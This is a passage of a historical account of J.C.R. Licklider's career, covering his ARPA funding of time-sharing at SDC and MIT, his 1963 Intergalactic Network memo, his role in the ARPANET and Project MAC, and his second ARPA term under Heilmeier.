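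At first Licklider's only staff was a secretary, which was enough because ARPA did not write its own contracts. It sent an "ARPA order" to another government office, which wrote the contract and assigned someone to collect the progress reports. Licklider mostly used the Office of Naval Research and the Air Force Office of Scientific Research, and less often the Army Research Office. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the Navy office dated from 1946 and had already paid for early computers, including one at MIT. Licklider knew the staff of these offices, and they welcomed the work because their own budgets were small. For urgent cases he could use the Pentagon's own purchasing service, and he believed one project had gone from concept to contract in two weeks.

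After some months Licklider got an assistant, Colonel Cleven, an astronomer and flyer. Cleven listened to the many visitors who had heard that the office had money, of whom perhaps one in 30 or 40 had something worth funding. The money also had a drawback for other agencies, because officials could now argue that the Navy needed no more money for computing when ARPA was paying for it.

### The budget and the choice of centers

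In 1988 Licklider remembered having about $14 million in all, of which $9 million or, more likely, $7 million went to SDC. He hoped to support about ten laboratories with the rest. Each needed a computer and people to run it, so he thought a laboratory needed at least $300,000 to achieve anything, and he wanted at least one to get well over $1 million. If $7 million was left after SDC, ten laboratories at the minimum would cost $3 million, leaving $4 million for larger grants. He also wanted to commit money three years ahead because he did not expect to stay long. But $7 million over three years is about $2.3 million a year, enough for only seven laboratories if the $300,000 was a yearly figure.

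The budget was smaller at first than he remembered. The computing program had $9 million in fiscal year 1963, $13 million in 1964 and $14 million in 1965, with about $2 million more for behavioural science in 1963. SDC's share started at about $6 million and fell to roughly a third of that by the time Licklider left. So the $9 million he remembered for SDC was probably the whole computing budget, and the $14 million came at the end of his term. He began with about $3 million outside SDC, just enough for ten minimal laboratories and no large one. He recalled cutting SDC "back a bit", but that cut and the growth in the total budget paid for much of what he started.

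His experience in Cambridge made him want several laboratories near one another. If a single group reported a result, nobody knew whether to believe it, but related work at Harvard, MIT, Lincoln Laboratory and BBN made each group more credible. He hoped to create similar clusters in Los Angeles or the San Francisco area. He also thought of starting one in Texas or the Midwest, but never got round to it.

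This meant that a few places got most of the money. Kita, drawing on Arthur Norberg and Judy O'Neill's history of the office, counts nine organisations among the first it funded. Aspray told Licklider that Wayne State, Michigan and Georgia Tech had sizeable computing centers but did not seem to have received computing money. Licklider replied that most university centers took in decks of cards and gave back printouts, and offered little promise for the research he wanted. He thought he had spent behavioural science money at Michigan.

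His reply explains why he did not spread the money evenly, but it doesn't show that he found all the best people. He chose them partly by reputation and partly through people he already trusted. Minsky, McCarthy and Fredkin had all worked with him at BBN and were on his 1963 mailing list of funded researchers. But he refused to fund BBN itself, to avoid a conflict of interest. When Leo Beranek, a BBN founder, complained, Licklider told him to deal with the ARPA director's office.

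### Time-sharing at SDC and MIT

Licklider first set out to get time-sharing running on the Q-32 computer at SDC. By Baum's account, ARPA rewrote SDC's contract in September 1962, a month before he formally started, to make time-sharing its main purpose. He wanted a system running in six months, and a team led by Jules Schwartz met the deadline in mid-1963. Licklider also gave a contract to Fredkin's new firm, Information International, so that Fredkin could bring the Cambridge approach to SDC. SDC's staff did not like being told what to do, and Licklider admitted that imposing his own vision had been "cheating a little bit".

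When the programs of people sharing a computer don't all fit in its fast core memory, the computer must copy one out to a drum or disc and read in the next while the users wait. Licklider worried that time-sharing "will not be much good without fast swaps", particularly on the large IBM machines that other centers had. The Q-32 could hold about 65,000 words in core memory, 400,000 on drums and 4 million on disc, according to Datamation (1964). People used it from teletypes as far away as Pittsburgh, but its six display screens were all inside the SDC laboratory.

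MIT supplied the first new proposal, for Project MAC, which stood for both "Machine-Aided Cognition" and "Multiple-Access Computer". Licklider visited MIT in mid-October 1962 and reached a tentative agreement with Fano, an electrical engineer, in early November. Licklider knew that many people in Washington would read the proposal, so he asked Fano to make it statesmanlike. It had to cover interactive computing and time-sharing, and treat computers as tools for communication as much as for calculation. Licklider had the formal proposal by mid-January 1963. Fano became the project's first director, although he had never wanted to manage a large research program and did not think he was qualified to.

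MIT's Project MAC, which ARPA funded, was called a project so that researchers could join without leaving their existing laboratories. MIT could largely choose which groups to include, but Licklider insisted on artificial intelligence, time-sharing and graphics. He also wanted striking examples of what interactive computing could do, above all the biologist Cyrus Levinthal's models of protein molecules. The grant grew to about $3 million a year. Much of the work had begun earlier. Fernando Corbató was already building a time-sharing system at MIT's Computation Center with Navy money, and Licklider said that his office could never have started it and got it going in the time he had. ARPA's money sped the work up greatly.

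At Licklider's suggestion, Project MAC opened with a two-month summer study in 1963. People came from the main computer research laboratories and could try both Corbató's system and SDC's. They held many meetings and wrote a few memos, but they didn't write a report because they reached no significant new conclusion. Fano remembered it as a great "get acquainted party" and thought that was exactly what Licklider had wanted.

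Some leading computer specialists thought the whole program wasted public money because interactive use wasted expensive machine time. According to Fano, Licklider answered that manufacturers could produce more computers on demand, but nobody could produce more creative people that way. The critics were right that interactive use wasted machine time in 1963, but Licklider was comparing the cost of that time with the cost of a researcher's, and he expected computing to keep getting cheaper.

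### Berkeley, Carnegie and Engelbart

The University of California at Berkeley already had a laboratory and a computer when Licklider joined ARPA, but not time-sharing. He described adding it as relatively simple, and remembered a system running there before he left, with graphics that made for good demonstrations. At the Carnegie Institute of Technology, he funded Allen Newell's research in artificial intelligence and work on time-sharing. Carnegie also had existing research to build on, and in April 1963 Licklider asked whether Alan Perlis's "threaded lists" there had already solved the problem of changing part of a program without retranslating all of it. Four of the nine organisations had money for artificial intelligence, which most other agencies were afraid to fund.

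Douglas Engelbart of Stanford Research Institute (SRI) was also studying how computers could help people think before ARPA funded him, with Air Force support on what Licklider called a shoestring. *Research on Computer Augmented Information Management* (Bourne, 1963) describes one Air Force contract in a series of SRI projects called "Augmented Human Intellect". Engelbart proposed to buy a local computer and build an interactive workstation. Licklider funded him but asked him instead to connect a display to the Q-32, several hundred miles away in Santa Monica. Engelbart found the first year "very unproductive".

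In Computerworld's *Happy birthday, Sputnik! (Thanks for the Internet)*, Leonard Kleinrock, who later helped develop the ARPANET, credits Licklider with letting researchers "run with research as they saw fit". That fits his treatment of MIT fairly well, but not of SDC or of Engelbart in his first year.

Kita finds the decision about Engelbart hard to reconcile with Licklider's reputation as a pioneer of interactive graphics. The time-sharing systems of the early 1960s handled displays poorly, and Wesley Clark, whose machine had impressed Licklider in the 1950s, had opposed time-sharing at MIT. Licklider usually argued that sharing saved money, but in 1962 he and a co-author had written that one person could now reasonably use a medium-sized computer alone. Kita concludes that Licklider wanted people to share programs and information as well as processor time, as in the "thinking centers"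 of his 1960 essay. That is plausible, and a memo Licklider wrote in April 1963 supports it. He also had a more immediate reason, since ARPA already owned the Q-32 and he hated to see it used for batch processing.

### The Intergalactic Computer Network

On 23 April 1963 Licklider wrote to the researchers he funded, postponing a meeting in Palo Alto. He addressed them as "Members and Affiliates of the Intergalactic Computer Network" and spent several pages on how their computers might work together. Each group would soon be writing its own languages, compilers and debugging programs, and he wanted to see all their plans "on one blackboard" before they were settled. He saw little point in every center making its own arbitrary choices, such as which symbol should mean "type the contents of".

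His main example was a psychologist working at a console at SDC. The psychologist has data from a listening experiment, showing the percentage of correct responses at different signal-to-noise ratios, and wants to fit curves to them. He has programs for fitting straight lines and a few other functions, but no good program for plotting the results on a grid. He searches the files at SDC, then those at other centers, and finds a suitable program on a disc at Berkeley. His own programs are in a language called JOVIAL and the Berkeley one is in FORTRAN, so he wants to bring it in already translated into machine instructions. His curve-fitting programs could then call it as they run.

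Straight lines and cubics fit badly, but a cumulative normal curve, which rises in an S shape, fits better. The psychologist looks for a lopsided version, finds that nobody has written one, and programs an improved fitting routine himself. He then stores the whole set of programs under a name he finds natural and hopes the network will warn him if the name breaks its conventions, so that other people can find his work.

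To borrow Berkeley's plotting program, someone would have had to translate it again for SDC's Q-32, which could not run machine instructions for Berkeley's computer. The alternative was to send the data to Berkeley and run the program there. Licklider did not mind choosing between moving programs and moving data himself at first, but he hoped the network would eventually do it automatically. He also asked how one center would interpret another's requests, and how to protect a public file while someone was changing it. He compared the first problem to science fiction about making contact with unknown beings, and suggested that centers might need an agreed way to ask "What language do you speak?"

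He did not try to build this network while he was at ARPA. He told Aspray and Norberg that he had deliberately put networking off because it was hard enough to get the individual systems to run. In History of Computer Communications' *The Intergalactic Network*, he explains that he chose a grandiose name because he did not expect to get to the network soon. "It was all we could possibly do to make timesharing systems work", he said. He invited AT&T to take part, but the company was not interested.

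### How military was it?

Licklider's 1963 memo barely discusses defense. He had meant to review ARPA's interest in command and control, but he had to catch a plane. He wrote that the armed forces needed solutions to many of the problems that researchers would meet anyway, and that ARPA could deal separately with any purely military ones. He felt little pressure to make a stronger military case. But an official in the Secretary of Defense's office wanted the money spent on something else, and had a junior colleague write a letter doubting the program's value. The colleague warned Licklider, and the two agreed to forget about the letter.

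Another official had 24 databases and a terminal connected to nothing, and wanted Licklider to link them. Most of the databases were designed for batch processing, and converting the records would have cost millions of dollars. Licklider refused, telling the official he would have what he wanted in ten years if the research succeeded. Licklider did respond to a White House request for work on teleconferencing, which was meant for a proposed force in which several countries might have to agree before going to war. His program set up experiments comparing face-to-face meetings with teletype conferences.

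Licklider argued that soldiers, business people and scientists all needed the same kind of computing, but he conceded that their needs diverged in particular projects. In speech recognition, for example, a scientist wants a machine that can follow continuous speech, while an intelligence officer may only need one that picks out "Secretary of Defense". Some projects suited both, such as a program that could act as a Morse code operator, but he said he would have had to make the military case more specific if he had stayed longer. The objection was a fair description of his term, because he had an argument for why the research should prove useful to the military but few projects that tested it.

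### Choosing a successor

Licklider had trouble finding a successor because most of his colleagues preferred spending government money in their laboratories to giving it out in Washington. He chose Ivan Sutherland, whose 1963 program Sketchpad let a person draw on a computer screen with a light pen. Sutherland was young and only an Army second lieutenant, so Ruina's successor, Robert Sproull, and others at ARPA had to arrange things so that a colonel would not report to him. Licklider called Sutherland "a true believer" in the same things, but they differed on at least one point. Sutherland expected that computers working directly with the outside world would eventually replace partnerships between a person and a machine.

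Licklider did not get a console in his own office at the Pentagon until a few days before he left in July 1964. It was connected to computers in Cambridge and California. Sutherland took over in September, and generals and admirals then came to try the console. He had to move it to a room big enough for only one person, because admirals would not touch the keys while junior officers were watching.

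Looking back in 1988, Licklider said of the technical work that there was "nothing I can point to with pride and say, 'I did that.'" He had gone for one year and stayed for two, which was too short to start and finish anything significant, so he had looked for projects already under way and helped get them ready to demonstrate. That description fits Corbató's system but is too modest for SDC's, which started because he insisted on it. He did claim to have been a good judge of people and to have brought them together as a community. He thought picking Sutherland may have been the best thing he did.

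## What did he do after leaving ARPA in 1964?

Licklider left ARPA for IBM, where he was a consultant to the director of research and saw his main job as moving the company into interactive computing. In *Interview of Joseph Carl Robnett (J.C.R.) Licklider* (Pelkey, 2016), recorded in 1988, he said that IBM was much harder to move than the universities. He gave talks about networks at the corporate headquarters. Eugene Fubini, who had helped persuade him to join ARPA, said he did not understand the excitement but would support the work anyway. Licklider also got permission to order about a dozen large display screens and some small computers. By the time IBM had built them, several people in the laboratory wanted each one.

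IBM had refused to build MIT a special time-sharing computer and was now trying to make up for it. Its new time-sharing system, TSS, was large and slow to develop, so Licklider turned to helping a group in Cambridge that was quietly building one about a tenth the size. As he remembered it, IBM sold perhaps two copies of TSS and 50 or 100 of the small system. He saw this happen several more times, with the simplest and least ambitious project winning because it was the only one anybody finished.

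Fano believes Licklider left IBM because its research environment did not suit him. That fits Licklider's remark that he was more of a promoter than a researcher in those years, though the demand for his displays suggests he persuaded some people.

While still at IBM, he took part in the planning conference for MIT's Project Intrex, held from 2 August to 3 September 1965. Intrex was to study how university libraries could use an information network, a subject close to that of *Libraries of the Future*, which came out the same year. According to *Licklider, Joseph Carl Robnett*, he wrote four of the 23 papers the organisers selected, including one on experiments in browsing and one on a measurement technique.

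He returned to MIT in 1966. Fano writes that he arrived as a visiting professor and took a permanent post the next year, while the encyclopedia article dates his appointment as a professor of electrical engineering to 1 December 1966. Other accounts give different dates, perhaps because he did not become director of Project MAC until 1968.

### "The Computer as a Communication Device"

In 1968 Licklider and Robert Taylor, a psychologist who had become IPTO's third director, published "The Computer as a Communication Device". They argued that people communicate by comparing their mental models of a subject. Nobody can inspect another person's mental model, so two people can talk for a long time without noticing that they disagree. If they put the model into a computer, both can look at it, run it and change it, and they soon notice the disagreement. Licklider and Taylor therefore expected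 that within a few years people would communicate better through a computer than face to face.

Licklider and Taylor's main example was a project meeting where people used Engelbart's system at SRI to call up material on shared screens. They thought the group did in two days what would normally have taken a week. This was only an impression, since nobody held the same meeting without the computer. The participants also sat in one room, so the example is weak evidence about communication at a distance. On that subject, Licklider and Taylor relied on a forecast that people at consoles would form communities based on shared interests instead of location. They worried that the network would widen the gap in opportunity if only a favoured few could get online.

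### His part in the ARPANET

The ARPANET, which connected the computers at ARPA's research centers, started running in 1969. Taylor began the project and brought in Lawrence Roberts, an engineer who had already tried linking a computer at Lincoln Laboratory to one at SDC. Licklider told Pelkey that his own thinking about networks was not "all that pertinent". By his account, the idea had been half a joke during his time at ARPA, Sutherland had done little about it, and it "ceased to be funny" only under Taylor. He said serious commitment came in 1967 or 1968.

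Roberts gave Licklider more credit, writing that he himself became interested in networks after an informal discussion with Licklider at a conference in Hot Springs, Virginia, in November 1964. When Pelkey read him this, Licklider could not confirm it. He remembered his own talk, and that Fano decided to take on Project MAC during the train ride to the meeting. But Fano made that decision in 1962, so Licklider was probably thinking of an earlier conference, and his failure to remember the conversation is weak evidence against Roberts's account.

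Once work on the network began, Licklider was mostly a supporter. He recalled a small meeting at the Pentagon where Wesley Clark convinced everyone that each center should have a separate small computer, called an IMP, to handle its network traffic. He and Engelbart also led a group on how people would communicate through the network. The group spent the meeting happily thinking of things that would take five years to build, and he was not sure they ever wrote a report. He said only Roberts's determination, and some control over the budget, made researchers work on the parts the network needed.

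Licklider also missed a chance to help the people planning the ARPANET. Paul Baran had already written eleven volumes on how to build such a network. Licklider had come across them, he thought in an Air Force study group, but he did not realise until very late that the planners had never heard of Baran's work.

### Director of Project MAC

Roberts wanted every center to give 10 or 15 per cent of its effort to the network. Licklider, who directed Project MAC from 1968 to 1970, told his staff to expect at least 10 per cent. He admitted that this was partly promotion and partly true belief. Most of the staff preferred their own research.

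He had hoped to arrive at the right time to make a big push on networking. But Multics, the large time-sharing system MIT was building to succeed Corbató's first one, had fallen behind schedule, and his main task was to get it finished.

In 1970 Minsky took his group out of Project MAC and founded a separate Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. The encyclopedia article attributes the split to the project's two objectives, machine-aided cognition and multiple-access computing. Licklider had insisted on combining them when he funded the project, so the departure undid part of his plan.

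### A construction kit for models

Licklider's own research at MIT addressed the difficulty of building models on a computer, which he had encountered at BBN while modelling pain. He explained why models mattered to him in a 1961 paper, after an audience had failed to follow a more general talk on the subject. According to Fano's summary, a model brings scattered evidence together in a form that people can easily understand and remember, and helps them plan further experiments. They can test the model by watching how it behaves, even when the evidence is only qualitative. Fano also infers that people learn which features of a model produce which behaviour by building it through trial and error, which requires being able to change the model quickly.

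When he returned to MIT, Licklider was disappointed by how little progress others had made on visual displays and on software that let people build models without writing elaborate programs from scratch. He formed a group in Project MAC called Dynamic Modeling, which attracted many graduate and undergraduate students and started building its system in 1969. He wanted researchers with moderate computer skills to be able to explore many kinds of models, mostly through a screen and a light pen.

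Fano compares the design to Tinkertoy, a children's construction set. The group wrote a large library of program modules, each with a description so that users could search for the ones they needed. Users would assemble some modules into a model and others into programs for investigating it. To try out Licklider's theory of pitch, for example, a user might look for modules that delay a signal, multiply two signals and average the result. The user would connect them, add a module to plot the output, and watch how the plot changed with different sounds. If no module did a particular job, the user would write one and add it to the library, which over time would come to hold the work of everyone who used the system.

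The library was close to what the psychologist in Licklider's 1963 memo had wanted, except that the psychologist had to search several centers for programs that might not fit together. It also resembled the stock of ready-made routines that Licklider had called for in 1960. Licklider wrote a significant part of the library himself, and it grew to about 2,000 modules.

The dynamic modeling project also grew in scope. Project MAC's *Progress Report VII*, for 1969–70, includes dynamic modeling among the laboratory's subjects. The next report has a single section on dynamic modeling, graphics and networks. Fano cites 13 pages on the group's work in the 1969–70 report and 55 in the 1972–73 report. By 1974 the system was meant for general software development and problem solving as well as modeling, and the group had renamed itself Programming Technology.

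The group had apparently completed all the components by early 1974, when Licklider went back to ARPA, but it still had to integrate them and make the system faster. Fano found no mention of the project in later progress reports and concluded that it had ended. He thinks it probably ended because ARPA's policy was to support no project for more than five years, which fits a start in 1969. Licklider never published an overall account of the system, and Fano suggests that he was disappointed with it or had decided that it was too demanding for the computers of the time.

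The system may have lasted a little longer than the project. MIT's *Programming Technology*, a laboratory page that seems to date from 1975, shows Licklider and Albert Vezza, who took over the group in 1974, discussing output from "their Dynamic Modeling System". Without a final report, it is hard to tell whether researchers outside the group could have used the system as Licklider intended. Its integration was unfinished, which is a bad sign because the design depended on modules fitting together easily. Licklider had also ignored the lesson he drew from IBM about keeping systems small.

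### Back at ARPA, 1974–75

Roberts left IPTO in September 1973 for Telenet, a commercial network company, and ARPA could find no other suitable replacement, so Licklider returned in January 1974. He had much less freedom in the job than before. The Vietnam War had strained the budget, and the Mansfield Amendment, which Congress passed while Licklider was at MIT, had required defense research to have a direct military purpose. Congress later softened the rule, but Telepolis argues that it had already pushed ARPA away from basic research.

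Stephen Lukasik, ARPA's director in 1974, wanted milestones in every proposal. In his first term, Licklider had met that demand by practically writing some proposals himself. In his second, he recalled, a Stanford proposal with excellent ideas caused an embarrassing dispute and had to be completely restructured. Lukasik was also enthusiastic about the ARPANET and had got ARPA's contractors onto it, which, Licklider noted, let Lukasik micromanage everybody's projects.

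Much of Licklider's work was now explaining research to people who doubted its value. In an October message, Licklider (1974) thanked Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory for a list of its results, though he had mainly wanted material on automatic programming, or getting computers to write programs. Early in 1975 he sent McCarthy, who ran the laboratory, detailed comments on a proposal and asked whether it could leave out all mention of chess. McCarthy replied with a Russian colleague's remark that chess was the fruit fly of artificial intelligence, meaning that it was useful for study whatever its practical value.

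By then ARPA had a new director, George Heilmeier, a physicist known for inventing the liquid crystal display. In an interview with DARPA (2007), he recalled reading every funding order before he signed it. He asked researchers what they were trying to do, what was new about it, what difference success would make to national security, how much it would cost and how anyone would measure progress. He thought some of the AI research was good but not helping national security, and he complained that researchers expected money without writing proper proposals.

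Licklider described the conflict in a long message to his researchers in April 1975. Telepolis quotes his warning that ARPA's leaders tended "to devalue basic research" in favour of immediate military problems. ARPA had spent more than $50 million on AI in a little over ten years, and Heilmeier wanted to know what the military had got for it. Licklider's office cited interactive debugging, much of time-sharing, and programs that did some kinds of chemistry, medical diagnosis and algebra about as well as experts. But Licklider thought officials who asked about results really wanted to hear about intelligent weapons.

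The two men's goals were closer than this suggests. Heilmeier wanted computers to read Morse code through noise, pick out key words in speech, help with sonar and reduce the military's software problems. Licklider wanted a system that could guide poorly trained mechanics through repairs, automatic interpretation of photographs, and a secure military network that included satellites and radio. He also wanted people to be able to speak to computers naturally. They disagreed mainly about whether research needed a military customer before it began.

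Licklider admitted that IPTO had always had weak connections with the rest of the Defense Department. He was unsure whether to fight the new policy, limit it or join in and steer it. In the end he proposed adding a group of engineering companies and military laboratories that would put the universities' results to use. He hoped that successful applications would eventually bring in more money for basic research too.

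For the coming year, ARPA's leaders kept the total AI budget level but told IPTO to fund applications from it too, and they wanted other agencies to pay for more of the basic research. Heilmeier remembered this as a bargain in which researchers worked on his near-term problems and he kept funding their longer-term work. University groups took on the Morse code and sonar problems and were, he said, reasonably successful. Licklider also planned new programs in computer memory and intelligent terminals, so the encyclopedia article is a little harsh in saying that his term lacked significant new initiatives. Another proposed program on management information did not get funding.

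The clearest loss was research on speech understanding. In April 1975 Heilmeier had just begun to support it, provided the military had a clear use for it. ARPA later ended the program even though, according to Telepolis, it had met its milestones. Marvin Denicoff of the Office of Naval Research said that Heilmeier had wanted to eliminate AI altogether and settled for "one pound of flesh". Heilmeier himself described a compromise in which both sides gave a little. Licklider later regretted not having been more patient with him, and noted that Heilmeier became a great promoter of AI at Texas Instruments.

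The ARPANET was easier to defend on military grounds. Licklider recalled that the military's message network, AUTODIN, took between two hours and two days to deliver a message that the ARPANET delivered in seconds. Officials still worried about which messages would have priority, so his office eventually set up a priority scheme. He had more trouble with the British Post Office, which ran the country's telephones. When ARPA wanted a satellite link to Britain, the Post Office asked for insurance on practically its whole plant and feared that callers from Europe would use the link to avoid a 15-cent toll.

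Licklider had worried that if he left before finding a strong successor, Heilmeier would appoint someone interested mainly in applications. Heilmeier did choose the successor himself, Colonel David Russell, who had been working with Licklider at IPTO. Licklider returned to MIT in the fall of 1975.

### Last years at MIT

In 1978 Licklider and Vezza published "Applications of Information Networks", a survey of what people might do with networks in offices, homes and government. They drew on experience with ARPANET mail, which had spread quickly because it was fast and informal. People could send a short, badly typed message to someone senior without giving offence, and the two did not have to be free at the same time, as they would for a telephone call.

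In "Computers and Government" (1979), he imagined a network of networks called the Multinet. He hoped that by 2000 it would help ordinary citizens follow what their government was doing and take part in it, but he warned that this depended on political choices. He thought the public needed the means to take part in decisions about computing, even if officials made those decisions in the public interest.

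Licklider reached MIT's mandatory retirement age in 1985 but remained at the Laboratory for Computer Science. He was unhappy with the state of networks when he spoke to Pelkey in 1988. The ARPANET had become so slow that he no longer found it worth using. He had a system for writing programs by drawing and connecting boxes on a screen, but sending one to someone else to try was prohibitively difficult because networks still handled little besides text. He blamed the separation between the computer and telephone industries, and a government that left everything to the market. He said that if he had gone to Washington in 1982 instead of 1962, he would have achieved nothing.

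Licklider received the Franklin V. Taylor Award of the Society of Engineering Psychologists in 1965. The psychology section of the National Academy of Sciences nominated him for membership in 1969, but after his election he chose to join the engineering section. According to Fano, his last research project still came from his interest in modeling how people hear. He received the Commonwealth Award for Science and Invention in 1990 and died on 26 June that year. The following April, the Acoustical Society of America held a session in his honour, with talks by Kryter, Miller, Pollack and other colleagues from his years in hearing research.
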